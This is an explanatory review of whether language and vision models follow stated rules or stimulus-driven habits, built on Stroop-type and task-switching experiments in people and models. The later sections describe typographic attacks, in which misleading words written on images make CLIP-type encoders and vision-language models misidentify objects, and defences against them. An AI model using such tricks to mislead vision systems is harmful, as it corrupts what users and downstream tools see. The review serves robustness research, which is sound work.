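# Whether language and vision models follow stated rules or stimulus-driven habits

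## Rules, habits and the models being tested

In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and are told to name the ink colour. If the word RED is printed in blue, the correct answer is "blue", but reading is so well practised that the word itself brings "red" to mind. The person's answer therefore shows whether they followed the instruction or read the word. If RED is printed in red, following the instruction and reading the word both give "red", so a correct answer doesn't show which the person did.

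Researchers now give items of this kind to language models, which continue a text, and to vision models, which take in pictures. They want to know whether a model's answer depends on the instruction it has just received or on what it learned in training to associate with the input. The input can be anything familiar that can be given a new correct answer, such as a digit, a film review or a word that a contract redefines.

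The *stimulus* is the input, or the part of it, that the answer is about (here, the coloured word). A *stated rule* is an instruction or definition in the prompt that fixes which answer is correct. A *habit* is an answer that a stimulus triggers because of earlier training, whatever the current rule. When applied to models, the word describes only behaviour and does not imply that they have a mind. *Reassignment* means changing the correct answer for a stimulus through instruction, examples or further training.

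| Case | Item, under "name the ink colour" | Rule's answer | Habit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | RED in red ink | red | red |
| Incongruent | RED in blue ink | blue | red |
| Neutral | XXXX in blue ink | blue | none |

A row of Xs is a common neutral item in experiments on people. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, a reanalysis of several such experiments, includes it. The *congruency effect* is the loss of accuracy, speed or probability on incongruent cases compared with congruent ones.

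Wrong answers should be sorted by type, because not all of them come from habit. If the item is the word RED in blue and the model answers "green", the habit of reading the word does not explain the error. A *habitual intrusion* is a wrong answer on an incongruent case that matches what the habit predicts, here "red". In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and separately counted how often a model's Stroop answer was the word itself. A low score made up mostly of intrusions suggests habit, while one made up of scattered errors may only mean that the model did not understand the task.

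### The three classic tasks

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had one hundred students name the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. They took 110.3 seconds per hundred items on average, 74 percent longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name the same colours printed as solid squares. Seventy other students did the reverse task, reading the words aloud. They took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words in conflicting ink than in black, a difference Stroop did not consider reliable. If conflict alone were enough to slow people down, it would have slowed both tasks. Stroop attributed the slower colour naming to "the habitual response of calling words". He compared incongruent items only with neutral ones, however. The congruency effect in the modern sense comes from later versions of the task, which add congruent items.

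In the flanker task, people respond to the letter in the middle of a string and ignore its neighbours. Wühr and Heuer (2026), in *Response Requirements Shape the Spatial Coding of Location-Specific Adjustments to Conflict Frequency*, give an example in which A and B call for the right key and C and D for the left. AABAA is then congruent and AACAA incongruent, and people respond faster to AABAA.

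In the Simon task, a coloured stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and people press a left or right key depending on its colour. Its location is irrelevant, yet people are slower when it appears on the opposite side from the correct key. In the original version, according to *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks*, people heard the word "left" or "right" in one ear and pressed the button matching the word, regardless of which ear they heard it in.

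Wühr and Heuer attribute the conflict in the Stroop and Simon tasks to overlearned associations, but the conflict in the flanker task to the task instructions. A flanker error is therefore not necessarily a sign of habit.

These tasks have to be adapted for models. Hou and colleagues replace the ink with a written colour label, since their models receive only text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, keep the ink because their models accept images, and they generate Stroop pictures from 15 colours and their names. Neither set of tests includes a Simon task, presumably because a model has no left and right key to press. A model's answer also doesn't come with a reaction time like the ones Stroop took with a stopwatch, and there may be no separate trials, so researchers count errors or read probabilities instead.

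### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. In the first and longest stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so only the *prompt* changes from one question to the next. The prompt consists of the instructions, examples and question that the user or developer supplies as context for the answer.

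From that context the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Write z<sub>i</sub> for the logit of token i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again to get the next one. At a setting called temperature zero, which Hou and colleagues use, the software always picks the most probable token. At temperature one, it picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

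For a Stroop item the two probabilities of interest belong to "blue" and "red". The *log-probability margin* is the log-probability of the rule's answer minus that of the habitual answer. When each answer is a single token, the sum in the denominator is the same for both and cancels:

log p(blue) − log p(red) = z<sub>blue</sub> − z<sub>red</sub>

A positive margin means that the model gives the rule's answer a higher probability than the habitual answer. If the rule's answer, "blue", has probability 0.60 and the habitual answer, "red", has 0.30, the margin is about 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, it is about 4.6. At temperature zero the model prints "blue" in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show that "red" was much more probable in the first.

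In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a letter flanker task on six open models, most of them from 2024, and recorded both the answers and their probabilities. Even when a model answered an incongruent string correctly, it tended to give the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent strings. They note that the models may have had trouble locating the centre of a string. Hou and colleagues counted errors in a larger and later set of models and still found an error rate 12.5 percentage points higher on conflicting flanker items. The probability method needs access to the logits, so de Langis and colleagues left proprietary models out of their experiments.

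A model trained only to predict text is not yet good at following instructions. Given "name the ink colour", it might continue with a second exercise question, since worksheets often look like that. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, which is called *instruction tuning*. They commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. This training strengthens rule-following, but it also creates new habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, is based on the observation that the people who write the example answers tend to follow one ideal of format, correctness and readability. A model tuned on tidy answers will tend to write tidy answers even when a user asks for something else.

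Vision models come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. One is the *contrastive encoder*, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, and the closer the lists are, the higher the score for the match. It generates no text. Training raises the scores of true image–caption pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs. To classify a picture with CLIP, an experimenter writes candidate captions and picks the one with the highest score. This procedure has no place for an instruction, so text such as "ignore the writing and name the object" would be scored as another caption.

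Here, a *vision-language model* (VLM) is a model that takes an image and a text together and writes its answer token by token. An experimenter can therefore keep the picture the same and change the rule. Wang and colleagues do this with photographs that carry a misleading label, asking for the object in one question and the written word in another. If a contrastive encoder matches a picture of a tennis racket to the word "skateboard" written across it, the result shows how strongly the word affects the score, but the encoder had no instruction to follow. If a VLM told to name the object gives the same answer, it has failed to follow a stated rule.

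### What a habit is when the weights are fixed

In a model with fixed weights, a habit is an association learned from the training data that makes a particular answer to a stimulus probable when no rule is in force. Unlike a person, the model cannot pick up or lose a habit during an experiment, although examples in the prompt can change its answers for as long as they stay there.

A simple way to measure a habit is to remove the rule and see what the model does. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) did this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using 870 ordered pairs of words and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from 2024. In one example, the model completes "The cat chased the tiny gray ___", where the usual word is "mouse" and the other word of the pair is "letter". Without any redefinition, the usual word had an average probability of 18 percent across all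 pairs (many other words fit such a blank), and the other word had roughly zero. After an instruction to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", and likewise for the other pairs, the usual word fell to 2 percent and the other word rose to 59 percent. A single later sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way could reverse this new preference.

Wu and Xiao (2026) made a similar check on much newer models in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. When they deleted the redefinition from a set of test items, the OpenAI models GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6 Astra went back to the usual meaning on about 98 percent of the items.

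Removing the rule shows how strong a habit is, but not how it became that strong. Experimenters had no control over that in most studies of models, though they often did in older experiments on people. Stroop's review of earlier work describes a 1912 experiment in which Culler trained people to react to red with the right hand and to blue with the left, and then swapped the two. It also describes Kline's 1921 finding that the strength of a first association affected how much it interfered with a second. Interference was small when people could recall the first association 15 to 40 percent of the time and close to its maximum at 45 to 70 percent. Above 70 percent, interference was moderate, and the old association sometimes helped. If anything like this holds for models, two stimuli in the same test may trigger habits of quite different strength, and an average over them hides the difference.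 Outsiders generally cannot look up how often a commercial model's training text contained a given pairing.

Small models let experimenters set the strength of an association themselves, while those testing large deployed models mostly have to work with the habits already there. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports further training of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on sentences with verbs that can take two forms, as in "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book". When the training data tripled the frequency of the conventional form for ten verbs, a score for how strongly that form blocks the alternative rose by 0.73, compared with 0.03 in a control condition. Tripling the frequency of the unconventional form instead lowered the score by only 0.29.

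### Where rules and habits conflict in use

Contracts often redefine ordinary words. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a confusingly similar name is missing from the list, the distributor would probably have to report it under the everyday meaning of the word, but not under the contract's definition.

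On 1,244 short test items that state a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0 percent. Questions about real contracts were harder. Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on them from 78.7 to 84.0 percent, correcting 163 answers but making 83 right answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty answer keys, since a model drafted the keys and Wu and Xiao found that the contracts did not support a number of them. Many systems also show a model only a few retrieved passages of a long document, and in Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments those passages included the relevant definition in just 29 to 44 percent of cases. A model that never received the definition has no stated rule to follow, so its wrong answer shows the habit without showing that the habit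 overrode a rule.

Many software projects now contain a file, often named AGENTS.md, with standing instructions for coding agents, which are models that edit a project's code with little supervision. A sample file in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) has the line "Use ES modules (import/export) syntax, not CommonJS (require)", a choice between two ways for a JavaScript program to load other code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and essentially never followed others. The study does not show whether habit explains the ignored instructions, because it does not separate project rules that go against common practice from rules that agree with it. An agent that would have written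 ES modules anyway complies with the sample line without using it, just as a person in the Stroop task who sees RED in red ink can name the ink color correctly by reading the word.

*Inverse IFEval* tests only instructions that go against what models learn in tuning, such as giving advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, writing code without comments, or deliberately answering easy questions wrong. This is closer to the Stroop task of naming the ink color when the word RED is printed in blue. OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, scored highest in English in September 2025, with 75.66 out of 100. However, the benchmark has no matched congruent version of each question, so its scores cannot separate the effect of habit from the difficulty of the task.

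## What reassigning answers can and cannot show

The Stroop task relies on a habit people have formed over years of reading. Psychologists can also create a conflict in the laboratory by giving people two tasks with the same stimuli and the same two keys. Zhou, Tian and Li (2025), in *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control in the composite design*, describe a common version with digits. In the odd/even task, people press the left key for odd digits and the right key for even ones. In the size task, they press left for digits smaller than five and right for larger ones. A cue shown with each digit indicates which task to do.

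| Digit | Key in the odd/even task | Key in the size task | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | congruent |
| 2 | right | left | incongruent |
| 8 | right | right | congruent |
| 9 | left | right | incongruent |

Someone who ignored the cue and always judged odd or even would get 1 and 8 right every time, but would get 2 and 9 right only when the cue called for the odd/even task. A person has to use the cue to press the correct key for 2 in both tasks.

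People can do this, but they are slower and make more mistakes on digits like 2 than on digits like 1. This difference is the *task-rule congruency effect*. It resembles Stroop interference, but a habit of pressing a certain key for each digit is only one of its two possible sources.

### Two sources of the congruency effect

One source of conflict is a direct association between digit and key. After some practice, a person has pressed right for 2 in one task and left for 2 in the other. Seeing 2 again brings both keys to mind, whether or not the person thinks of it as even or small. The person has only ever pressed left for 1, so 1 causes no conflict.

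The other source is a conflict between the two rules. A person who knows both may apply both to the digit, even though only one is in force. One rule then assigns the digit to the right key because it is even, and the other assigns it to the left key because it is small. This conflict can occur the first time a digit appears in the experiment, before the person has had a chance to associate it with a key.

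The type of error helps with Stroop items but not here, because there are only two keys. The wrong key for 2 is always the one the other rule requires, and also the one a direct association would produce.

Zhou and colleagues ran two experiments, each blocking one of the sources. In the first, they replaced the digits with four unfamiliar symbols. One group of 41 people memorised the correct key for each of the eight combinations of cue and symbol, without learning what the symbols meant. They had no rules that could conflict, yet they pressed the wrong key on 4.0 percent of incongruent trials and 1.0 percent of congruent ones. A second group learned which digit each symbol stood for and used the odd/even and size rules. They pressed the wrong key on 12.4 percent of incongruent trials and 3.0 percent of congruent ones.

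In the second experiment, people saw patterns of circles and judged either whether the top or bottom half of the screen had more circles, or whether the left or right half did. One group saw patterns that practically never repeated, so they could not have associated any pattern with a key. They were still 31 milliseconds slower on incongruent patterns. A group that saw the same four patterns throughout was 55 milliseconds slower.

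Either conflict between rules or learned associations can be enough to produce a congruency effect. The larger effect with repeated patterns suggests that associations add to the conflict between rules, but the size of an effect is a poor guide to how much of it comes from habit. Zhou and colleagues had expected a larger effect in people who only memorised keys than in those who used the rules. Instead, the effect on response times did not differ between the groups, and the effect on errors was smaller in the memorising group.

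The memorising group pressed the wrong key on only 2.5 percent of all trials, so they could reliably give different answers to the same symbol under different cues. They did this by learning eight separate answers, without any rule about odd or small numbers. A correct answer to a reassigned stimulus therefore shows that the person used the cue, but not that they worked the answer out from a rule.

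### Congruency effects in people who do not know the rules

Zhou and colleagues' memorising group still saw symbols whose correct key changed with the cue. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) removed that conflict too in *Target-Response Associations Can Produce Response-Congruency Effects Without Task-Switching Costs*. They showed 24 students eight figures, each a black or white circle or hexagon with its own distinctive detail. Four figures appeared only in a colour task and the other four only in a shape task, so each figure had just one correct key throughout.

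In Stage 1, the students memorised the key for each figure. In Stage 2, each figure had a frame around it, which the instructions described as meaningless. The students learned in Stage 3 that the frames indicated two tasks. The left key was correct for white figures in the colour task and for circles in the shape task, and the right key was correct for black figures and hexagons. A white circle was therefore congruent and a black circle incongruent, but the students could not have known this in the first two stages.

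Even so, the students were 39 milliseconds slower on incongruent figures in Stage 1 and 30 milliseconds slower in Stage 2, probably because each colour and shape usually went with one key. Three of the four white figures required the left key, and so did three of the four circles. A white circle thus had two features that usually went with its key, while a black circle had one that usually went with its key and one that usually went with the other. The students said they had relied on the unique details, but Li and colleagues suggest that the students had also passively learned the associations with colour and shape.

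Li and colleagues also measured the *switch cost*, which is how much slower people are when the task differs from the one on the previous trial. They could do this even in Stage 1, because each figure belonged to one task. The cost was close to zero in the first two stages and rose to 100 milliseconds in Stage 3, once the students knew the rules. In a second experiment, with new figures and another 24 students, it rose to 177 milliseconds. The switch cost may therefore help tell the two strategies apart, since a congruency effect with no switch cost suggests that people are using associations, while a switch cost suggests that they are applying the task rules. However, students in the first experiment made 3.8 percentage points more errors on switch trials in Stage 1, which does not fit this pattern. Li and colleagues attributed this to the small number of trials, and they found no such cost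 when they ran more trials in the second experiment.

In their companion study, *Exploring the Limitations of the Shielding Function of Categorization Rules in Task-Switching*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) looked at what happens when a simple rule lets people ignore the distracting features. They printed digits inside bars that were filled or unfilled and vertical or horizontal. Half of the 48 students memorised an arbitrary list, pressing left for 2, 5, 7 and 8 and right for 1, 3, 4 and 6. The other half followed a rule, pressing left for odd digits and right for even ones. Neither group needed to look at the bars until Stage 3, which introduced tasks about filling and orientation. A second experiment, with 52 other students, replaced the bars with a large and a small arrow, which pointed in the same direction or in opposite directions.

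The table gives the results for Stages 1 and 2, before anyone knew the task rules that made an item congruent or incongruent. Figures are in milliseconds, and a dagger marks those that did not differ reliably from zero.

| Experiment | How people chose the key | Congruency effect, Stages 1 and 2 | Switch cost, Stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first | memorised figures | 39, 30 | 15†, 5† |
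| Li and colleagues, second | memorised symbols | 68, 56 | 4†, 8† |
| Guo and colleagues, bars | memorised digits | 21, 29 | 3†, 6† (both groups) |
| Guo and colleagues, bars | odd/even rule | 3†, 0† | 3†, 6† (both groups) |
| Guo and colleagues, arrows | memorised digits | 61, 39 | 23, 26 |
| Guo and colleagues, arrows | odd/even rule | 37, 23 | −4†, 8† |

With the bars, only the students who had memorised the digits showed a congruency effect. This suggests that people who apply a simple rule can ignore irrelevant features that slow down people who rely on associations, so a congruency effect could serve as another diagnostic. The statistical evidence is modest, because the test of whether this group difference was specific to the first two stages fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

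The arrows undermined both diagnostics. The students using the odd/even rule now showed a congruency effect, and those who had memorised the digits showed a switch cost, although they knew nothing about the arrow tasks. Guo and colleagues suspect that people process arrows quickly because arrows are so common in everyday life. If so, people can follow a rule and be slowed by a habit on the same trial. Guo and colleagues also note that people tend to associate small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right, so the digits themselves may have drawn attention to the direction of the arrows.

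### Testing the rule on new stimuli

A more direct way to find out whether someone knows a rule is to give them a stimulus they have not seen before. Suppose a person has practised the odd/even task with only 1, 2, 8 and 9. If they know the rule, they can press right for 4 straight away. If they have only memorised the key for each of the four digits, they have to guess and will be right about half the time. Li and colleagues propose this kind of test to check whether their students had worked out the rules without realising it, because the students' own accounts might be unreliable.

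Zhou and colleagues in effect gave this test on every trial to the group whose circle patterns never repeated. That group took about 150 milliseconds longer to respond than the group with four repeated patterns, but did not make reliably more errors. Its members must have been applying something more general than memorised answers.

Some new stimuli can be answered correctly without knowing the rules. Suppose Li and colleagues' first experiment included a new white circle with an unfamiliar detail. A student who had passively associated white and circles with the left key would press left, which is correct. A new black circle is a better test, especially if it appears once in each task, because the correct key is the right one in the colour task and the left one in the shape task. The student's associations with black and with circles give no reason to change keys between tasks.

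Failing the transfer test is harder to interpret than passing it. A person who knows the odd/even rule may still press the wrong key for 4 because they misread the cue. Outsiders can rarely inspect a language model's training text, so it is easier for them to guarantee that a combination of instruction and stimulus is new than that the stimulus itself is new.

### Habits that appear only under time pressure

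A habit can exist without causing errors. In most conflict tasks people decide when to respond, and *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) points out that this lets them wait until the urge to give the habitual answer has passed.

*The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment in which people learned which key to press for each of four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days of practice. The experimenters then changed the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people could take as long as they liked to respond, the extra practice made little difference. They needed an average of 44 trials to master the new arrangement after four days of practice and 40 after a single session. This result alone would suggest that no habit had formed.

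The experimenters then controlled how much time people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The stimulus appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, they guessed among the four keys and hit the old one about a quarter of the time. With roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, people who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than chance. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one.

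Habitual errors did not rise in this way after minimal practice. People in both conditions had learned the old keys and might still have remembered them. If remembering the old answer were enough to cause the errors, the errors would have appeared after minimal practice too.

A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose the habitual answer becomes ready at time T<sub>old</sub> after the stimulus appears and the correct answer becomes ready at a later time, T<sub>new</sub>, both varying from trial to trial. Once the correct answer is ready, it replaces the habitual one. If the two times vary independently, and leaving guesses aside, the probability of pressing the old key at time t is

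P(old key at t) = P(T<sub>old</sub> ≤ t) × [1 − P(T<sub>new</sub> ≤ t)]

For example, suppose that after 0.45 seconds the old answer is ready on 90 percent of trials and the new answer on 40 percent. People will press the old key when only the old answer is ready, which happens on 0.90 × 0.60 = 54 percent of trials. If after 0.9 seconds the old answer is ready on every trial and the new one on 95 percent, they will press the old key on only 5 percent. The habit is no weaker at 0.9 seconds than at 0.45, but people rarely act on it.

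*Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports a similar decline in habitual responses in another remapping experiment, after six days of training. Compared with trials that allowed 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, people gave the habitual response to reassigned stimuli 19 percentage points less often when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and 28 points less often when they had 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Even in the shortest interval, they were right 89 percent of the time on stimuli whose keys had not changed, so they weren't just guessing. A parallel experiment that made an outcome worthless, instead of changing the keys, did not show the decline.

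A habit can also slow people down even when they answer correctly. *The evaluation of devaluation* cites a later study in which people with more training adapted to the new keys but took longer to respond correctly than people with minimal training.

People can also make fewer habitual errors because they prepare the correct response sooner, even if the habit is just as strong. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* reports two experiments that used forced response times in conflict tasks to estimate separately how long people needed to prepare the habitual and the correct response. As its title indicates, reward sped up preparation of the correct response.

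### Estimating the two influences

Psychologists have also tried to estimate the strength of the rule and of the habit from accuracy alone. Larry Jacoby developed the *process dissociation procedure* to separate deliberate recollection from a vague sense of familiarity in memory research. It compares a condition in which two influences lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to different answers. In 1994, Lindsay and Jacoby applied it to the Stroop task, using congruent and incongruent items as the two conditions (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). Because people rarely make mistakes in an ordinary Stroop task, Lindsay and Jacoby made them respond before a deadline.

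Let W be the probability that the habit of reading the word produces an answer, and C the probability that the rule of naming the colour does. On a congruent item, the person is right if the habit produces an answer, or if the habit doesn't but the rule does:

congruent accuracy = W + C(1 − W)

On an incongruent item, the person is right only if the rule produces an answer and the habit doesn't:

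incongruent accuracy = C(1 − W)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves W. Dividing incongruent accuracy by (1 − W) then gives C.

Suppose someone gets 95 percent of congruent items and 60 percent of incongruent items right. Then W = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and C = 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92. On these estimates, the person nearly always names the colour correctly when the word does not get in the way, so a low score on incongruent items need not mean that they are bad at naming colours. The model also predicts that they will answer with the word itself on 35 percent of incongruent items and make some other error on 5 percent. A very different mix of errors would mean that the model does not fit.

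Lindsay and Jacoby tested the method by changing one influence at a time. Using faded colours changed the estimate for colour naming but not the one for word reading. Changing the mix of items mainly affected word reading. Its estimate was 0.56 when most items were congruent and 0.30 when most were incongruent, while the estimate for colour naming barely moved, from 0.84 to 0.88. A second experiment gave 0.53 and 0.27 for word reading and 0.59 and 0.58 for colour naming. These results support the method, but they also show that W measures how much a habit affects answers in a particular test, rather than a fixed property of the habit, since people had presumably not become worse readers when the mix of items changed.

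The estimates depend on several assumptions, including that the habit determines the answer whenever both influences produce one. If the rule determines it instead, incongruent accuracy is C, and congruent accuracy is C + W(1 − C). The same scores of 95 and 60 percent then give C = 0.60 and W = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.88, so the habit now looks very strong and the rule fairly weak. Counting errors can't show which assumption is correct, because under either one the person should answer with the word on 35 percent of incongruent items.

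The equations also assume that the two influences are independent, so that the rule is equally likely to produce an answer whether or not the habit does. If the habit always wins, the estimate of C depends on this assumption, but the estimate of W does not. The value of 0.92 for C describes the rule only on trials where the habit produced no answer. On the other 35 percent of trials, the habit determined the answer, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether the rule also produced one. Without independence, the overall value of C in the example could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95.

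Guessing is also a problem when there are few possible answers. The equations count a trial as wrong if neither influence produces an answer, but with two keys a guess is right half the time. Correcting for guessing leaves W at 0.35 in the example and lowers C from 0.92 to 0.85.

Psychologists have argued about the independence assumption since the method appeared. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the two estimates in memory experiments, which they took as evidence against independence. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or words can create such correlations even if the influences are independent on each trial, and a later statistical analysis by Rouder and colleagues supported them. When Curran and Hintzman gave people more time to study a list in another experiment, the estimate for recollection rose, but the estimate for familiarity unexpectedly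 fell. Jacoby obtained the same result with their instructions. He then changed the instructions so that people were less likely to check the first word that came to mind, and the results were consistent with independence. Whether the assumption holds may therefore depend on the instructions, even when the material is the same.

### Whether rule and habit are separate systems

W and C need not be the outputs of two systems in the mind, one automatic and one controlled. An influential model of the Stroop task from 1990 works without such a division. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built a neural network, a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. One pathway leads from the printed word to the response, and another, with weaker connections, leads from the ink colour to the response. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism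 Spectrum Disorders* describes the instruction in this model as a pattern of activity that gives extra support to the pathway for the current task. The colour pathway needs this support to overcome the stronger word pathway.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the colour pathway has a strength of 1 and the word pathway a strength of 2. The instruction leaves the relevant pathway at full strength and reduces the other to 30 percent. When someone names the ink colour of the word RED printed in blue, "blue" scores 1 and "red" scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the answer is "blue" by a margin of 0.4. When they read the word, "red" scores 2 and "blue" scores 0.3, so the answer is "red" by a margin of 1.7. The instruction weakens the irrelevant pathway by the same proportion in both tasks, but the ink hardly affects reading while the word strongly affects colour naming, as Stroop found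 in 1935.

Cohen and colleagues concluded from their simulations that the traditional distinction between controlled and automatic processing needed reconsideration. When two processes compete, the weaker one suffers interference and needs attention, and psychologists had treated both as signs of a controlled process. Colour naming may therefore seem controlled only because it competes with a stronger process.

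The same example shows why process dissociation cannot settle the question. If softmax turns the scores for "red" and "blue" into probabilities, the simplified network names the colour correctly on 83 percent of congruent items and 60 percent of incongruent ones. Putting these figures into Lindsay and Jacoby's equations gives W = 0.23 and C = 0.78. Yet the network produced every answer by adding the support from both pathways, so neither a habit nor a rule produced any answer alone. Balota reports that Lindsay and Jacoby accepted that their results were compatible with parallel-processing models such as this one. They were not trying to decide between such models.

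*An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects* (Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer, 2020) takes a different approach, based on memory. Each time the model responds to a stimulus, it stores a record of the stimulus, the decision and the key. When a similar stimulus appears, the model retrieves earlier records, which bias it towards the keys they contain. Recent records influence it more than old ones. The model also stores instructions as records, which link a cue to a task or a decision to a key. In this model, rules and habits therefore both consist of stored records, but differ in where the records came from, how many there are and how recent they are.

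This model produces congruency effects and offers another explanation of switch costs. Consecutive trials can share more features when the task stays the same, since the same cue can appear twice in a row only if the task repeats. If the digit 3 appears twice in the odd/even task, the correct key is the same both times, and the memory of the first trial helps with the second. If 7 appears first in the odd/even task and then in the size task, the correct key changes from left to right, and the memory of the first trial interferes. Schmidt and colleagues argue that most of the switch cost comes from such repetitions, although they accept that repeated features did not account for all of it in an earlier analysis.

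If they are right, a switch cost is weaker evidence of rule use than Li and colleagues supposed. But Li and colleagues' data limit this objection. The frames around the figures could repeat in Stage 2 as well as in Stage 3. In their second experiment, the switch cost was 8 milliseconds in Stage 2, when people thought the frames were meaningless, and 177 milliseconds in Stage 3, once they knew the rules. Seeing the same frame twice cannot explain this difference by itself. Repeating a decision such as "white" might explain part of it, since people had no reason to make that decision before Stage 3.

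Under either model, an experiment can measure how much an answer depends on the current instruction and how much on earlier training, even if a single system handles both. If the stimulus stays the same and only the instruction changes, a consistent change in the answer must be due to the instruction. In Cohen and colleagues' network, this comparison measures how strongly the instruction favours one pathway, and in Schmidt and colleagues' memory model it measures the effect of the stored instructions. If the instruction stays the same and only the amount of earlier practice changes, as in the remapping experiment, a difference in errors must be due to practice. Practice strengthens a pathway in the network and adds records in the memory model.

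## Conflict tests with pictures

When a picture contains writing, researchers can easily change the rule without changing the stimulus by asking about the object in one question and the word in another. But the earliest tests used contrastive encoders, which do not answer questions. Their results show how strongly written words can affect a model's output, relative to the rest of the picture, when the model has been given no rule.

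### Written words and CLIP

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that adding text to an image could make CLIP ignore what the image showed (recounted in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. Later models have shown the same weakness. *SCAM* (2025) is a large collection of photographs of real scenes containing misleading words, along with copies that have the words removed and copies that have them added back digitally. Both encoders and VLMs lost significant accuracy on the photographs with misleading words, though VLMs built on larger language models were less susceptible.

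Many VLMs process images with a CLIP-type encoder, so they can inherit its susceptibility to misleading text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes a way to locate the parts of CLIP involved and intervene on them without retraining. The same intervention in the encoders of several recent VLMs substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. The susceptibility therefore probably arises partly in the encoder.

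Written colour names also affect CLIP's choice of caption. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) gave CLIP a Stroop test with colour names on a white background. The highest-scoring caption named the ink colour for 16.7 percent of the images and the written word for 81.1 percent.

CLIP could recognise colours. When Arias and colleagues showed it a coloured shape on a coloured background, it matched captions beginning "The color of the object is" to the shape's colour 83 percent of the time, and captions about the background to the background's colour 81 percent of the time. The wording of a caption can thus steer CLIP from one coloured region to another, which is the closest it comes to following an instruction. The same approach failed with colour words on coloured backgrounds. With each of the five wordings they tried, CLIP chose the written word most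 often and the ink colour on at most 2.4 percent of images.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used a smaller and tidier set of 10 congruent and 90 incongruent pictures, made by printing each of ten colour words in each of ten inks. They scored every picture against ten captions about the word, such as "The text says red", and separately against ten captions about the ink. On congruent pictures, CLIP chose the right caption every time. On incongruent pictures, it got the word right 97.8 percent of the time and the ink 20.0 percent. SigLIP-2, a later encoder from Google, got the word right 100 percent of the time and the ink 5.6 percent.

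Teker and colleagues also tested a nearly neutral case by replacing the colour words with pseudowords such as GREL and GRIV. About 78 percent of CLIP's answers then matched the ink colour. CLIP could usually name the ink colour when no colour word competed with it, so its low score on real colour words was mostly due to interference.

A further control makes the source of the interference less clear. The researchers printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It seems to have done well on GREL and GRIV only because no caption contained those letters. CLIP appears to have a general habit of matching visible letters to a caption that contains them, whether or not the letters name a colour.

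None of these experiments tests a stated rule, because CLIP is not given an instruction. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an encoder that takes an instruction along with the image. Given a photograph of one kind of object with the name of another written on it, the encoder could represent either the object or the text, depending on the instruction. Telling it to ignore the text also made it more resistant to typographic attacks.

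### The same picture with two questions

VLMs that answer in text allow a proper test of rule-following. Wang and colleagues built the largest such test, with 4,410 items covering seven kinds of conflict, and gave it to 47 models.

For some items, an image generator made matched pictures in three steps. It first produced a realistic picture of an object, such as a horse. It then added a sentence identifying the object as something else, usually from the same broad category. Finally, it replaced the wrong name with the right one, keeping the font, size, colour and position of the text. The last two pictures, one incongruent and one congruent, should differ only in the name. The text may clutter the picture or cover part of the object, but it does so equally in both, so clutter cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

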